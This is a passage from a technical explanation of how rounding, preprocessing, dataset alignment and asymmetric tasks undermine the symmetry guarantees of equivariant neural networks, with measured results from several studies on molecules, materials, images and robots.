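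Rounding also prevents Transformers from computing some perfectly symmetric functions. If an FP32 program repeatedly adds 1, the total stops at 16,777,216, because 16,777,217 lies halfway between two FP32 numbers and rounds back down. Park and colleagues use this effect to show that long sequences can become indistinguishable. In an 8-bit format with two binary digits after the leading 1, every Transformer gives the same outputs for 12 copies of token A followed by 24 of B as for 11 copies of A followed by 25 of B, except at the twelfth position. No Transformer can therefore output the number of A's at every position. The proof requires sequences of at least 36 tokens in this format and about 75 million in FP32. Hardware usually adds 8-bit products in a longer format, which raises the minimum length.

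### Measured errors in different number formats

GPUs multiply matrices much faster in shorter formats. On one generation of NVIDIA chips, TF32, which keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1, has 7 times the peak speed of FP32, and an 8-bit format has 30 times. In *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models Through Low-Precision Emulation*, Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) measured how such formats affect rotation equivariance.

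They tested two networks. UMA predicts the forces on atoms, and MALOQ predicts a Hamiltonian, the matrix that describes a material's electrons. They ran the main equivariant layers of each network in different number formats, rotated the input through a range of angles, and recorded the largest component of the difference f(gx) − g f(x). They set a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, ten times stricter than the one used by e3nn, a widely used library of equivariant layers. For the last column of the table, they ran one set of trained MALOQ weights in each format on 32 molecular structures absent from training.

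| Format | Binary digits after the leading 1 | Gap just above 1 | Equivariance error, both networks | MALOQ's prediction error relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | within 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.001 | just outside 10⁻⁴ | 1.22 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.008 | about two orders of magnitude further out | 2.5 |

Low precision also hurt training. A copy of MALOQ that used BF16 in its equivariant layers throughout training ended with about 4.8 times the loss of a copy trained at near-FP32 accuracy.

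These figures don't show how much of the extra prediction error comes from broken symmetry. A low-precision number format makes the network's calculations less accurate in every orientation, including those it trained on, so the error would probably rise even without rotation.

Lu and colleagues preserved the symmetry on the fast hardware by splitting each FP32 matrix into slices of 8-bit integers, multiplying the slices, and combining the results in FP32. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the order of the terms within each slice product has no effect. With two slices per matrix, both networks stayed within the 10⁻⁴ tolerance, MALOQ's prediction error was within 0.2% of the FP32 value, and its training steps ran up to 3.9 times as fast.

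A software default can lower numerical precision without the user noticing. Peltre, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *E3J*, compared several libraries of equivariant operations with a 64-bit reference on random inputs. Nearly all had errors of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for tensor products, which combine two equivariant features into a third, and about 10⁻⁷ for message passing. The exception was the version of e3nn written in JAX, a numerical computing framework, with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. JAX may use half-precision arithmetic for matrix products unless the user sets the precision option to its highest level.

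This comparison measures accuracy, but accuracy limits the equivariance error. Let f be the exact function and f̂ the program that computes it with rounding. Since f is equivariant,

f̂(gx) − g f̂(x) = [f̂(gx) − f(gx)] − g[f̂(x) − f(x)].

Each bracket is a rounding error. If g preserves lengths, the equivariance error is at most their sum, or about twice the error at a single input. With JAX's default setting, e3nn could have an error of up to about 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within its own tolerance of 10⁻³ but above the stricter one.

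A measured error is easier to interpret next to the smallest and largest values the test can produce. For signals on a sphere, *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) reports an error of about 10⁻¹⁴ for a map that changes nothing, where only rounding contributes. Reaching that level requires 64-bit arithmetic. The error is about 0.1 for a deliberately broken layer that adds 1 to the samples in the northern hemisphere.

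Repeating a test in 64-bit arithmetic also helps identify the cause of an error. Rounding error should fall by a factor of several hundred million, while an error from aliasing or a programming mistake should stay about the same. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) rotates one structure 300 times and attributes the remaining deviations to rounding because they are several orders of magnitude smaller than the outputs. That explanation is probably right, though deviations that small can have other causes.

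The gap that Wang found between exactly equivariant and augmented networks also appeared in *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026), which tested 1,000 random rotations.

### How the error grows through layers

Each layer receives the rounding error of the layers before it and adds its own. Assaad, Downey and colleagues (2022), in *VN-Transformer*, bound the total for an attention network whose features are three-dimensional arrows. Suppose the equivariance error of layer k alone is at most εₖ, and its Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch a distance, is Lₖ. For two layers,

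f₂(f₁(gx)) − g f₂(f₁(x)) = [f₂(f₁(gx)) − f₂(g f₁(x))] + [f₂(g f₁(x)) − g f₂(f₁(x))].

The first bracket is at most L₂ε₁, because its two inputs to f₂ differ by at most ε₁. The second is at most ε₂. A third layer multiplies the sum of these bounds by L₃ and adds ε₃, and so on through the network.

Suppose each of three layers adds an error of 10⁻⁷, and the second and third layers can amplify differences in their inputs by factors of up to L₂ = 10 and L₃ = 3. The bound on the total error is then (3 × (10 + 1) + 1) × 10⁻⁷, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, of which the first layer's error accounts for 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. When later layers can amplify differences this much, extra precision reduces the worst-case error most in the early layers.

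Rounding error in real networks can be far below this kind of bound. In the untrained network of Luu and colleagues, the error did not grow from the first block to the third. The bound is also hard to compute because it requires a Lipschitz constant for every layer. Assaad and colleagues had those constants for their linear layers but not for their activation functions or attention.

They also deliberately gave up exact symmetry to solve a different numerical problem. An equivariant linear layer cannot add a constant vector, so points close to the origin can produce features too small for the format to represent, which become zero. This made training on several accelerators unstable. They therefore added a constant vector of length ε = 10⁻⁶ to each output channel. Since these vectors don't rotate with the input, the layer's equivariance error can reach 2ε√C for C channels, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵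 for 256 channels. Accuracy on the shapes of ModelNet40 rose from 88.5% to 90.8%, and the average error in forecasting vehicle paths fell from 4.91 to 3.95. They attribute both gains to more stable training, so a violation larger than FP32 rounding was worth accepting here.

### Thresholds and ties

A step that makes a yes-or-no decision has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change near the threshold can flip the result. Spiking networks consist largely of such steps. Each neuron accumulates its input over several time steps and sends a 1 (a spike) when the accumulated value reaches a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Luu and colleagues built a spiking network that is exactly equivariant to quarter turns and traced how rounding affects it.

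In an untrained stack of three blocks, rotating the input changed none of about two million spikes. In a full network with four blocks, a half turn flipped a single spike in the second block. That neuron's value was within rounding error of the threshold, and the rotation had changed the order in which the convolution added its terms. By the fourth block, about one spike in a thousand differed. The largest relative change in the final scores was 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, and no predicted class changed. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic removed these differences.

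After training, between about 3 and 85 spikes per million differed in the deepest block. No spikes differed in the untrained stack, and Luu and colleagues suggest that training pushes many neurons close to the threshold. The trained network still made the same prediction for each test image in every pose.

Flipped spikes make the usual equivariance error look much larger than rounding error. Each flip changes one entry by 1, so the relative error is the square root of the ratio of flips to spikes. If 2.7 in a million entries flip and 20% of the entries are spikes, the error is about 0.004, tens of thousands of times the rounding error in the values that determine whether each entry spikes. The measured error was 0.003.

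Other networks also make decisions that rounding can change. Adaptive subsampling compares sums of squares, and when two sums are nearly equal, the order of addition can determine which candidate is selected. Rounding can also cause a discontinuous canonicalization to jump. Networks for molecules usually ignore neighbors beyond a cutoff distance, so rounding can add or remove a neighbor that lies right at the cutoff. Designers commonly make each neighbor's contribution fade smoothly to zero at that distance, so including or excluding such a neighbor has almost no effect.

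When candidates tie exactly, a common rule is to take the first in the list, which makes the result depend on their order. Suppose a robot's planner finds two equally good pushes, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. Reversing their order in the list would change which one it chooses. If the scene is its own mirror image, no mirror-equivariant rule can choose just one of them, because reflecting the scene leaves it unchanged but exchanges the two pushes. The program has to choose at random or use a rule that breaks the symmetry. In practice, rounding often makes the two costs differ in their last digit, so the planner's choice can change with the pose.

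### When rounding changes the result

For most predictions, rounding error is far too small to matter. *Tensor Channel Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Polarizability Prediction* (2026) tests FP32 networks that predict how strongly an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. Averaged over 64 rotations, the best network had an equivariance error of 0.000028 and a prediction error of 0.15 in the same units, more than 5,000 times as large.

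A change of at most ε in each logit can flip a classifier's answer only if the margin between the top two logits is at most 2ε. Suppose 1% of inputs have margins below 0.1, spread evenly over that range. An error of 10⁻⁶ could then flip the answer for about one input in five million, while an error of 0.01, which a low-precision number format can cause, could flip it for one in 500.

Small differences between large numbers are more vulnerable to rounding error. The total energy of a water molecule, counting all its electrons, is about −2,080 electronvolts, so a thousand molecules have about −2.08 million. FP32 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, whereas the typical thermal energy at room temperature is 0.026 electronvolts. Some simulations hold the pressure steady by proposing random changes of volume and accepting each one with a probability that depends exponentially on the change in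 energy. A rounding error of 0.125 electronvolts can alter that probability by a factor of more than 100. Subtracting the large constant energy of the separate atoms before summing avoids most of the problem. Forces don't have this problem, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

On a GPU, the order of addition can also vary from run to run, because parallel processes add their terms as they finish. The program then returns slightly different energies f(x) for the same input x. Peltre and colleagues warn that this would make simulations with random volume changes unstable. But their speed tests of such simulations included several kernels they list as non-deterministic, so the instability may not always occur.

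Long rollouts can amplify rounding errors until they are visible. In the earlier example of a chaotic system where discrepancies double at each step, 64-bit arithmetic, with errors near 10⁻¹⁶, only delays a discrepancy of 0.1 from step 20 to about step 50. After that, rotating the scene no longer just rotates the prediction. The average error over many scenes may still be the same in both orientations, because there is no obvious reason for rounding to favor one. Sorted sums throughout the network would remove the discrepancy entirely for reordered lists, and for quarter turns of images in a group-convolution network, because neither transformation rounds the input.

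## Preprocessing that fixes a preferred direction or order

Rounding usually changes only the last digits of a prediction, but a preprocessing step that lacks the symmetry can change it completely, even when the network that follows is exactly equivariant. Most programs have such steps, which rescale coordinates, crop photographs or build lists of neighboring atoms before the network runs.

Let p be the preprocessing, f the network and F(x) = f(p(x)) the whole program. The guarantee of equal error on transformed inputs has to hold for F, because F is what people use. If f is equivariant and p commutes with the transformation, meaning that p(gx) = g p(x), then

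F(gx) = f(p(gx)) = f(g p(x)) = g f(p(x)) = g F(x).

If p does not commute with g, the second equality fails. Then p(x) and p(gx) may lie on different orbits, and the architecture does not relate the network's outputs on them. For an invariant network, p(gx) only has to lie on the orbit of p(x). Any step after the network, such as converting forces back to physical units, must commute with g as well.

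### Scaling each axis separately

Many programs rescale each coordinate axis so that every input fills the same range, such as −1 to 1. A rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high, centered on the origin with its sides along the axes, becomes a square because the program doubles its vertical coordinates and leaves the horizontal ones unchanged.

If the rectangle is turned by 45 degrees before the program runs, its corners lie at (1.06, 0.35), (0.35, 1.06) and the two opposite points. The shape now spans −1.06 to 1.06 on both axes, so the program divides both by 1.06 and preserves the 2-to-1 proportions. A rotation-invariant classifier therefore receives a square for the original rectangle and a 2-to-1 rectangle for the turned one, and no rotation turns one into the other. After a 20-degree turn, the program produces a parallelogram with angles of about 78 and 102 degrees. A quarter turn only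 swaps the two axes, so a test that used only quarter turns would miss the problem. Resizing an object's bounding box to a square distorts a photograph in the same way.

Subtracting the centroid (the average position) and dividing by the largest distance from it preserves the symmetry. Rotating the points by R also rotates their centroid c, so each difference becomes Rxᵢ − Rc = R(xᵢ − c). Rotation does not change the lengths of these differences, so the divisor stays the same. The rectangle ends up with sides of 1.79 and 0.89 at every angle. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) gives the same proof for the joint positions of a human body, with a root-mean-square distance as the divisor.

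Standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole training set. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that this changes the directions of velocities. With means of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1, the velocity (3, 4), which points 53 degrees above the horizontal, becomes (1, 4), which points 76 degrees above it. Subtracting a nonzero mean also distorts speeds. If the mean velocity is (1, 0), an object moving at (1, 0) appears to stand still, and one moving at (-1, 0) appears to move twice as fast.

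In a dataset with no preferred direction, the mean velocity would be zero and all the standard deviations would be equal, so standardization would not affect the symmetry. It breaks the symmetry when the training data favor some orientations, which is when the guarantee matters most.

Dividing each axis by a different fixed number leaves the program exactly symmetric, but under the wrong transformations. Suppose the program halves the horizontal coordinate and then applies a rotation-invariant network. The network gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the program gives the same answer for the raw points (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its answers are constant along ellipses instead of circles. In the earlier example, where points farther than 1 from the origin are "outside", this program would make mistakes even on the training quadrant.

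The remedy is to scale all components of a vector by the same number. *Isometric Transformation Invariant and Equivariant Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) divides by a single standard deviation computed over all components, without subtracting a mean. For tables that mix several kinds of features, *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023) recommends normalizing each vector or tensor by its own norm and treating quantities with different units separately.

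Designers often have a reason for scaling the axes separately. In the training set of 3D trajectories in *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023), the vertical coordinates have a much smaller scale than the others. Scaling each axis separately corrects this but breaks rotation symmetry. Scaling all axes by the same factor keeps the symmetry but leaves the vertical coordinates small relative to the others. The paper proposes a scheme meant to adjust the scale without losing the symmetry.

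### Grids, crops and patches

The next table lists common steps with the symmetry that each one breaks.

| Step | What it breaks | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling each axis to the same range | Rotation | Quarter turns, shifts, reordering |
| Dividing space into voxels | Rotation and shifts | Quarter turns about the grid's center, whole-voxel shifts |
| Cropping to a square | Rotation | Quarter turns about the crop's center |
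| Cutting an image into patches | Shifts | Whole-patch shifts, and quarter turns if the patches fit the image |
| Keeping only the K nearest neighbors | Rotation and reordering, when distances tie | All three symmetries when no distances tie |
| Writing a set as a sequence | Reordering | Reordering, if the program first sorts the items by a fixed rule |

A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and records which of them contain part of a shape. Li, Pirk and colleagues (2016) note in *FPNN* that researchers typically used only 30 cubes along each side, because the computation needed for 3D convolution grows with the cube of the resolution. Rounding to such a coarse grid can change the shape. On a line with cells one unit wide, points at 0.9 and 1.1 occupy two cells. If both move by 0.2, to 1.1 and 1.3, they occupy only one.

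A translation-equivariant network cannot correct this, because no shift of the grid turns two occupied cells into one. The anti-aliasing methods for fractional shifts do not help, because they treat the stored values as samples of a smooth curve, and occupancy is binary. Li and colleagues give the network a smoother input by converting the grid into distances from the nearest occupied cell, but those distances are still measured from the rounded positions. Among 3D rotations, only the 24 that map a cube onto itself preserve the grid exactly.

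Rotating a square photograph inside its frame leaves black corners, which cover about 17% of the frame after a 45-degree turn. These corners alone lower accuracy, according to Edixhoven and colleagues, so a test on rotated photographs can overstate the effect of the rotation. The corners also reveal the angle, and an unconstrained network trained on rotated copies could learn to use them. This is mostly not a problem for images of digits, because their background is already black.

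Edixhoven and colleagues set every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the frame to zero. Rotation about the circle's center maps the circle onto itself, so this crop commutes with rotation, apart from interpolation. It discards about 21% of the image. They cropped both training and test images, since otherwise the black border would have appeared only in testing. The crop also helps when a camera turns about the center of its view. New scenery then enters the corners of a square frame, and removing them leaves the same scene rotated.

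The first layer of a vision Transformer is in effect a convolution whose window and stride both equal the patch width, often 16 pixels, so the earlier condition for quarter turns applies. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image meets the condition because 224 − 16 is a multiple of 16, but a 230-pixel image does not.

Even when the rotated patches line up with the original patch grid, a quarter turn changes the order of the patches in the sequence and the order of the pixels inside each patch. An equivariant network has to account for both changes, which the first layer of an ordinary vision Transformer does not do.

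### Neighbor limits and the order of atoms

In networks for molecules and materials, the number of neighbors within the cutoff distance varies a lot from atom to atom, which wastes memory and computation. *From Evaluation to Design* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common alternative of keeping only the K nearest neighbors, so that every atom has a list of the same length. Because distances do not depend on the molecule's pose or the order of its atoms, this step commutes with rotations, shifts and reorderings unless two candidates are equally far away and the list has room for only one.

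Such ties are common in crystals, and *Complete and Efficient Graph Transformers for Crystal Material Property Prediction* (2024) discusses them. In a simple cubic crystal with spacing 1, each atom has 6 neighbors at distance 1 and 12 at distance 1.41. A limit of 10 neighbors keeps the first 6 and only 4 of the 12. If the program takes the first four in its list, they might lie in the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The pulls of all 12 would cancel, but the pulls of these 4 add up to a net force along x, where the true force is zero.

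Listing the atoms in a different order can change the direction of the force. Rotating the crystal can do the same, because rounding then makes some of the 12 distances differ in the last digit and so determines which 4 the program keeps. The resulting change in the force is much larger than the rounding error.

*Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) proves that no fixed deterministic tie-breaking rule removes the jump. If two points tie for the last place in a neighbor list, moving them by an arbitrarily small amount can make the rejected one closer, which abruptly changes the list and can make the predicted energy jump too. According to *Smooth Dynamic Cutoffs for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a strict neighbor limit gave a highly jagged energy surface, while a fixed cutoff distance gave a smooth one.

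Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problems that neighbor limits cause. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* notes that earlier work had found that these limits speed up training without raising the test error. However, its own simulations failed to conserve energy when the number of neighbors was limited, so its model keeps every neighbor within 6 ångströms.

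Liu and colleagues instead make the ranking smooth. An ordinary ranking counts how many neighbors are closer than neighbor j. Theirs gives neighbor j of atom i the rank

rank(j) = Σ σ((dᵢⱼ − dᵢₖ)/d₀), with the sum over all neighbors k of atom i,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and d₀ sets how gradual the rise is. A tied neighbor, including j itself, counts as one half. The network then weights each neighbor by exp(−r²/(1 − r²)), where r is the rank divided by K, and drops it if r reaches 1.

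In the cubic crystal, with a small d₀, each of the 12 tied neighbors has rank 6 + 12 × ½ = 12. A limit of 10 therefore drops them all, and a limit of 20 keeps them all with weight 0.57. Tied neighbors always receive the same weight, so the program needs no tie-breaking rule. A rounding error in a distance changes the weights only slightly.

Writing a set as a sequence imposes an order more directly. *ADAPT* (Dramko, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the energy of silicon crystals with defects by padding each structure to 220 atoms and passing it to a fully connected network. Such a network generally has different weights for each slot, so listing the same atoms in another order can change the predicted energy. Sorting the atoms by their x-coordinate would remove the dependence on file order, but it would make the sequence depend on the crystal's orientation.

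Language models for materials receive crystals as text, which has to list the atoms in some order even though the order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original texts from copies with the atoms shuffled, and it was right 95% of the time. The text format's developers had found that shuffling the atoms during training made the generated crystals worse.

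### Datasets in a standard orientation

Sometimes the people who made a dataset have already aligned its contents. The classifier test described earlier detects this without information about how the data was produced. Lawrence and colleagues train a small network to distinguish original items from randomly rotated copies, using equal numbers of each, and measure its accuracy on held-out items, so chance is 50%.

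The highest possible accuracy depends on the group. If every digit is upright and the rotations are the four quarter turns, a perfect classifier correctly labels all the originals and three quarters of the rotated copies. The other copies are rotated by zero degrees and look like originals, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. The classifier reached 86.9% on MNIST. High accuracy shows that the data are aligned, but low accuracy might only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect the alignment.

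QM9, the collection of small molecules, scored 98.3%. After random rotation of the whole dataset, the score fell to 50.0%, as expected. Lawrence and colleagues trace the alignment to CORINA, the commercial program that generated the 3D structures and has options for orienting molecules. ModelNet40, the collection of 3D objects, scored 93.9%.

The alignment is a preprocessing step run on the dataset but not on new inputs. If users could apply the same deterministic rule to every new molecule, it would act as a canonicalization and make the whole pipeline invariant. But CORINA's rule is not public, so a molecule prepared with another program reaches the network in a different orientation.

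Lawrence and colleagues trained the same kind of unconstrained network with and without randomly rotated training data, and tested each on the original and rotated test sets. They also trained an equivariant network, whose results appear only once in the table because rotating the test data should not affect them. The QM9 task is to predict a molecule's dipole moment, which describes how unevenly its charge is distributed.

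| Model | Test orientation | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM9 dipole error (debye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without rotation | Original | 78.1% | 0.275 |
| Trained with rotation | Original | 62.0% | 0.245 |
| Trained without rotation | Random | 16.9% | 0.471 |
| Trained with rotation | Random | 62.4% | 0.243 |
| Equivariant network | Any | 60.1% | 0.131 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy on the original test set by 16 points, probably because an object's orientation gives some clue to its category. On QM9, augmentation reduced the error even on the original test set, and the equivariant network's error was less than half that of the network trained without rotation. Both datasets are strongly aligned, so alignment alone does not predict whether a symmetric model will do better on aligned data.

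Symmetry may help on QM9 because small groups of atoms point in many directions even when whole molecules are aligned. An equivariant network can apply what it learns about a group of atoms in one orientation to the same group in another. Consistent with this, the alignment test scored only 65.9% on small neighborhoods cut from QM9 molecules. But small neighborhoods of ModelNet40 objects also showed little alignment, with a score of 55.6% for neighborhoods of 10 points compared with 96.6% for all 1,024 points. Variety in local orientation may therefore explain why symmetry helps on QM9, but not why it hurts on ModelNet40.

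When a dataset is aligned, a random split gives the training and test sets the same alignment, so the test error estimates the risk only at the original orientation and does not measure failures on rotated inputs. Someone comparing the first two rows for ModelNet40 would choose the network trained without rotation, even though its accuracy falls to 16.9% on randomly rotated objects.

Dramko and colleagues found a larger gap for a Transformer that predicts the forces on atoms from their raw coordinates. The errors below are totals over their test set.

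| Training | Error, original orientation | Error, random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 passes through the data, no augmentation | 4.32 | 121.67 |
| 80 passes, with augmentation | 8.92 | 9.00 |
| 320 passes, with augmentation | 4.17 | 3.49 |

After equal training, the network without augmentation was twice as accurate on the original test set, but its error was 28 times as large on rotated structures. The augmented network needed four times as many training passes to match it at the original orientation. A laboratory that always sets up its crystals in the same orientation might never encounter the failure. Li and colleagues made a similar judgment about ModelNet40, rotating the training and test shapes at random about the vertical axis only, because sensors can often detect which way is down but not which way an object faces.

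### Checking the whole pipeline

Checking a complete program requires transforming the raw input before any preprocessing, running every step, and comparing the output with the transformed output for the original input. In the rectangle example, rotating the preprocessed input would mean rotating a square, and the invariant classifier would pass. The human-pose study rotates the normalized joint positions about the pelvis. Its normalization commutes with rotation, so rotating before that step would give the same result. But this check does not test earlier steps, such as finding the joints in a photograph.

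Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, ran checks of this kind on 64 pretrained models that predict the energies and forces of atoms. To test rotation, they applied eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms and averaged the differences in energy and force. The score is exp(−(a + b)), where a is the average energy difference in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) and b is the average force difference in meV per ångström. A score of 0.37 means that a + b is about 1.

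The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula that depends only on the distances between atoms, served as a control and scored 1.000 on the same test. Most models with built-in rotation equivariance scored above 0.98, while several families that learn the symmetry from data scored close to zero. Some of the difference between models comes from rounding, since many run in 32-bit arithmetic and others in 64-bit.

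Another of their tests changes only the description of a crystal. A program stores a crystal as one cell that repeats in every direction, and many different cells describe the same crystal. The test replaces the cell with a slanted one, combines eight copies into a larger cell, shifts all the atoms by the same amount, and shuffles the order in which they are listed. The energy per atom should stay the same each time.

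The M3GNet model scored 0.98 on the rotation test but only 0.29 on this one. Its network uses only local neighborhoods, so Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect an error in the code that builds the neighbor list for the slanted cell. The rotation test used an isolated cluster with no repeating cell, so it could not have revealed such an error.

The test inputs should therefore resemble those the program will process in use. In a cluster of 13 atoms, each atom has only 12 others around it, so a limit of 20 neighbors never takes effect and the rotation test cannot detect any error it would cause in larger systems. Perfect crystals are useful test inputs because they contain ties. Rotations by general angles can reveal errors that quarter turns miss. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, comparing p(gx) with g p(x) after each preprocessing step shows which step first breaks the symmetry.

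## Tasks whose correct answers do not share the symmetry

A model can be exactly equivariant from raw input to final output and still fail on transformed inputs, because the proof of generalization also requires the correct answers to transform the same way as the model's outputs. Testing the model alone cannot check this requirement. For example, an equivariance error of zero shows that a classifier gives a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, but not that they should have the same label.

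### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced three terms for how a model's symmetry can relate to a task. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* applies them to each pair of an input x and a transformation g. If x occurs in the data, the model's equivariance is correct when gx also occurs and its answer is x's answer transformed by g. It is incorrect when gx occurs but has some other answer, and extrinsic when gx never occurs.

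When a digit classifier is invariant to half turns, its invariance can be correct, incorrect and extrinsic for different digits in the same dataset. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so invariance is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so invariance is incorrect. An upside-down 4 does not look like any of the ten digits, so invariance is extrinsic.

These definitions use a single distribution for training and testing. An unseen transformation is extrinsic with respect to the training data, and it can be classed as correct or incorrect only once the transformed inputs appear. For example, if 9s appear only after training, a rotation-invariant classifier that reads 6s correctly will label as a 6 any 9 that has the same shape as a rotated 6.

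### The error floor for invariant models

An invariant classifier gives a single answer for each orbit, so if the inputs in an orbit have different labels, it must be wrong on some of them. Let p(z) be the probability of an input z. If the classifier answers c on an orbit, its errors there have total probability

Σ p(z), with the sum over all z in the orbit whose correct label is not c.

The best choice of c is the label with the most probability in the orbit. The probability of the inputs with other labels is the orbit's total dissent, k. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so the errors add up:

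error rate ≥ Σ k, with the sum over all orbits.

For continuous groups, an integral replaces the sum. A sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach this bound, but no amount of data or training can get below it. The 2022 paper proved a version for finite groups, assuming that x and gx are equally likely, and the general version drops that assumption.

Suppose every 9 is a 6 turned by 180 degrees, and the ten digits are equally common. Each 6 and its rotated 9 are then equally likely, and a rotation-invariant classifier gets at least one of them wrong because it gives both the same label. Since 6s and 9s make up 20% of the inputs, it misclassifies at least 10% of all inputs. If 6s made up 15% of the inputs and 9s 5%, the best such classifier would label both as 6, and the minimum error rate would be 5%.

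Models that predict numbers have a similar lower bound on their error. The best invariant prediction is the average of the correct answers in the orbit, and the remaining squared error is their variance. If two equally common inputs in an orbit have the answers 2 and 6, the best prediction is 4, with a squared error of 4. For an equivariant model whose group preserves lengths, the lower bound is the variance of the correct answers after each is transformed back to a common pose. This variance is zero if the task has the symmetry.

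*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these bounds to calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An invariant classifier that gives 6 and 9 a probability of 50% each is well calibrated on those digits but misclassifies half of them.

### How close real networks come to the floor

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* tests the bound by classifying digits with a network that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of an unconstrained convolutional network.

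| Digits | Printed, unconstrained | Printed, invariant | Handwritten, unconstrained | Handwritten, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 95.0% |

On printed digits, the invariant network scored 92.5%, above the 90% maximum implied by the 10% error floor. This is probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts, so the two are not always in the same orbit. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, and the network lost less accuracy on them. It lost more on handwritten 2s and 5s, because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

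In another experiment, a robot learned to copy demonstrated actions using a network equivariant to left-right reflection, so mirroring the scene mirrored the action. Mirroring is correct when the robot stacks a triangle on a cube, but incorrect when it sorts objects by pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. An equivariant network cannot distinguish left from right, so it can succeed at sorting only half the time. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, its success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% when the tasks are evenly split. The measured success rates closely matched this limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's stayed fairly stable.

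Extrinsic equivariance has an error lower bound of zero, because the transformed inputs never occur, so their answers cannot conflict with those for the originals. The 2022 paper found that models with extrinsic symmetry could even do better on the original task. But extrinsic equivariance can also make a task harder. In a variant of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace had different sets of gray shades, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The equivariant network had to learn which shades marked the left side, and it succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

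Building a symmetry into a model can cause errors even when the data never contradict that symmetry. For example, a linear classifier can perfectly separate four points in space labeled by whether they lie above or below a horizontal plane, but a linear classifier that is invariant to reflection in that plane has to ignore height. If the points, seen from above, form a square whose opposite corners have the same label, no straight line classifies more than three of them correctly. A more flexible invariant classifier could classify all four. Edixhoven and colleagues similarly found that exact invariance reduced accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 photographs.

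### When consistency guarantees an error

If every 9 is a rotated 6, an invariant classifier gives each 6 and its matching 9 the same label, so it mislabels the 9 whenever it labels the 6 correctly. Its accuracies on the 6s and on the matching 9s therefore add up to at most 100%, and a classifier that labels 99% of the 6s correctly gets at most 1% of those 9s right. Training on 9s can help an unconstrained network that confuses the two digits, but an invariant classifier can only reduce its errors on one digit by making more on the other.

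The symmetry is often missing because the model's input leaves out part of the physical situation. The laws of motion have no preferred direction, but objects near the ground fall downward. Suppose a rotation-equivariant network receives a mug's shape and predicts the mug's acceleration when someone drops it. The correct answer is 9.8 meters per second squared downward, whichever way the mug is turned.

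If all the training mugs are upright, the network can fit the data perfectly by predicting an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² toward the mug's base. Equivariance then forces it to predict that a mug on its side will accelerate sideways, an error of 13.9 m/s², and that an upside-down mug will accelerate upward, an error of 19.6 m/s². Equivariance would make these predictions correct if gravity turned with the mug.

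Training on mugs in every orientation would expose the problem but not solve it. The correct accelerations, rotated back to a common pose, point in all directions and average to zero. The best equivariant prediction is therefore zero acceleration, which is off by 9.8 m/s² in every orientation.

Walls can also reduce a symmetry. Wang found that PushT, the simulated table with a T-shaped block, is rotationally symmetric to within about 0.00002 pixels as long as the block stays away from the edges. When the block touches a wall, only the quarter turns of the square table remain symmetries. With a tilted camera, like the one in EquiVLA's experiments, rotating the physical scene no longer rotates the image, so the network's symmetry applies to the wrong transformation even if the scene is symmetric.

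### Breaking the symmetry by degrees

Wang tested how much symmetry an exact model needs by changing the rule that moves the simulated point clouds so that it also squashes each cloud along a fixed vertical axis. At each step, a point moves toward the horizontal plane through the cloud's center by a fraction g of its distance from that plane. At g = 0 the rule is fully symmetric, and at g = 0.8 the asymmetric part is larger than the symmetric part. Subtracting the average position does not remove the squashing, because the squashing does not move the center.

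As before, the networks trained on a 90-degree wedge of orientations. For testing, Wang labeled new clouds at all orientations with the actual rule, because rotated copies of existing examples would have had wrong labels whenever g was above zero.

The table gives the prediction error over all orientations, where predicting no change scores 1.
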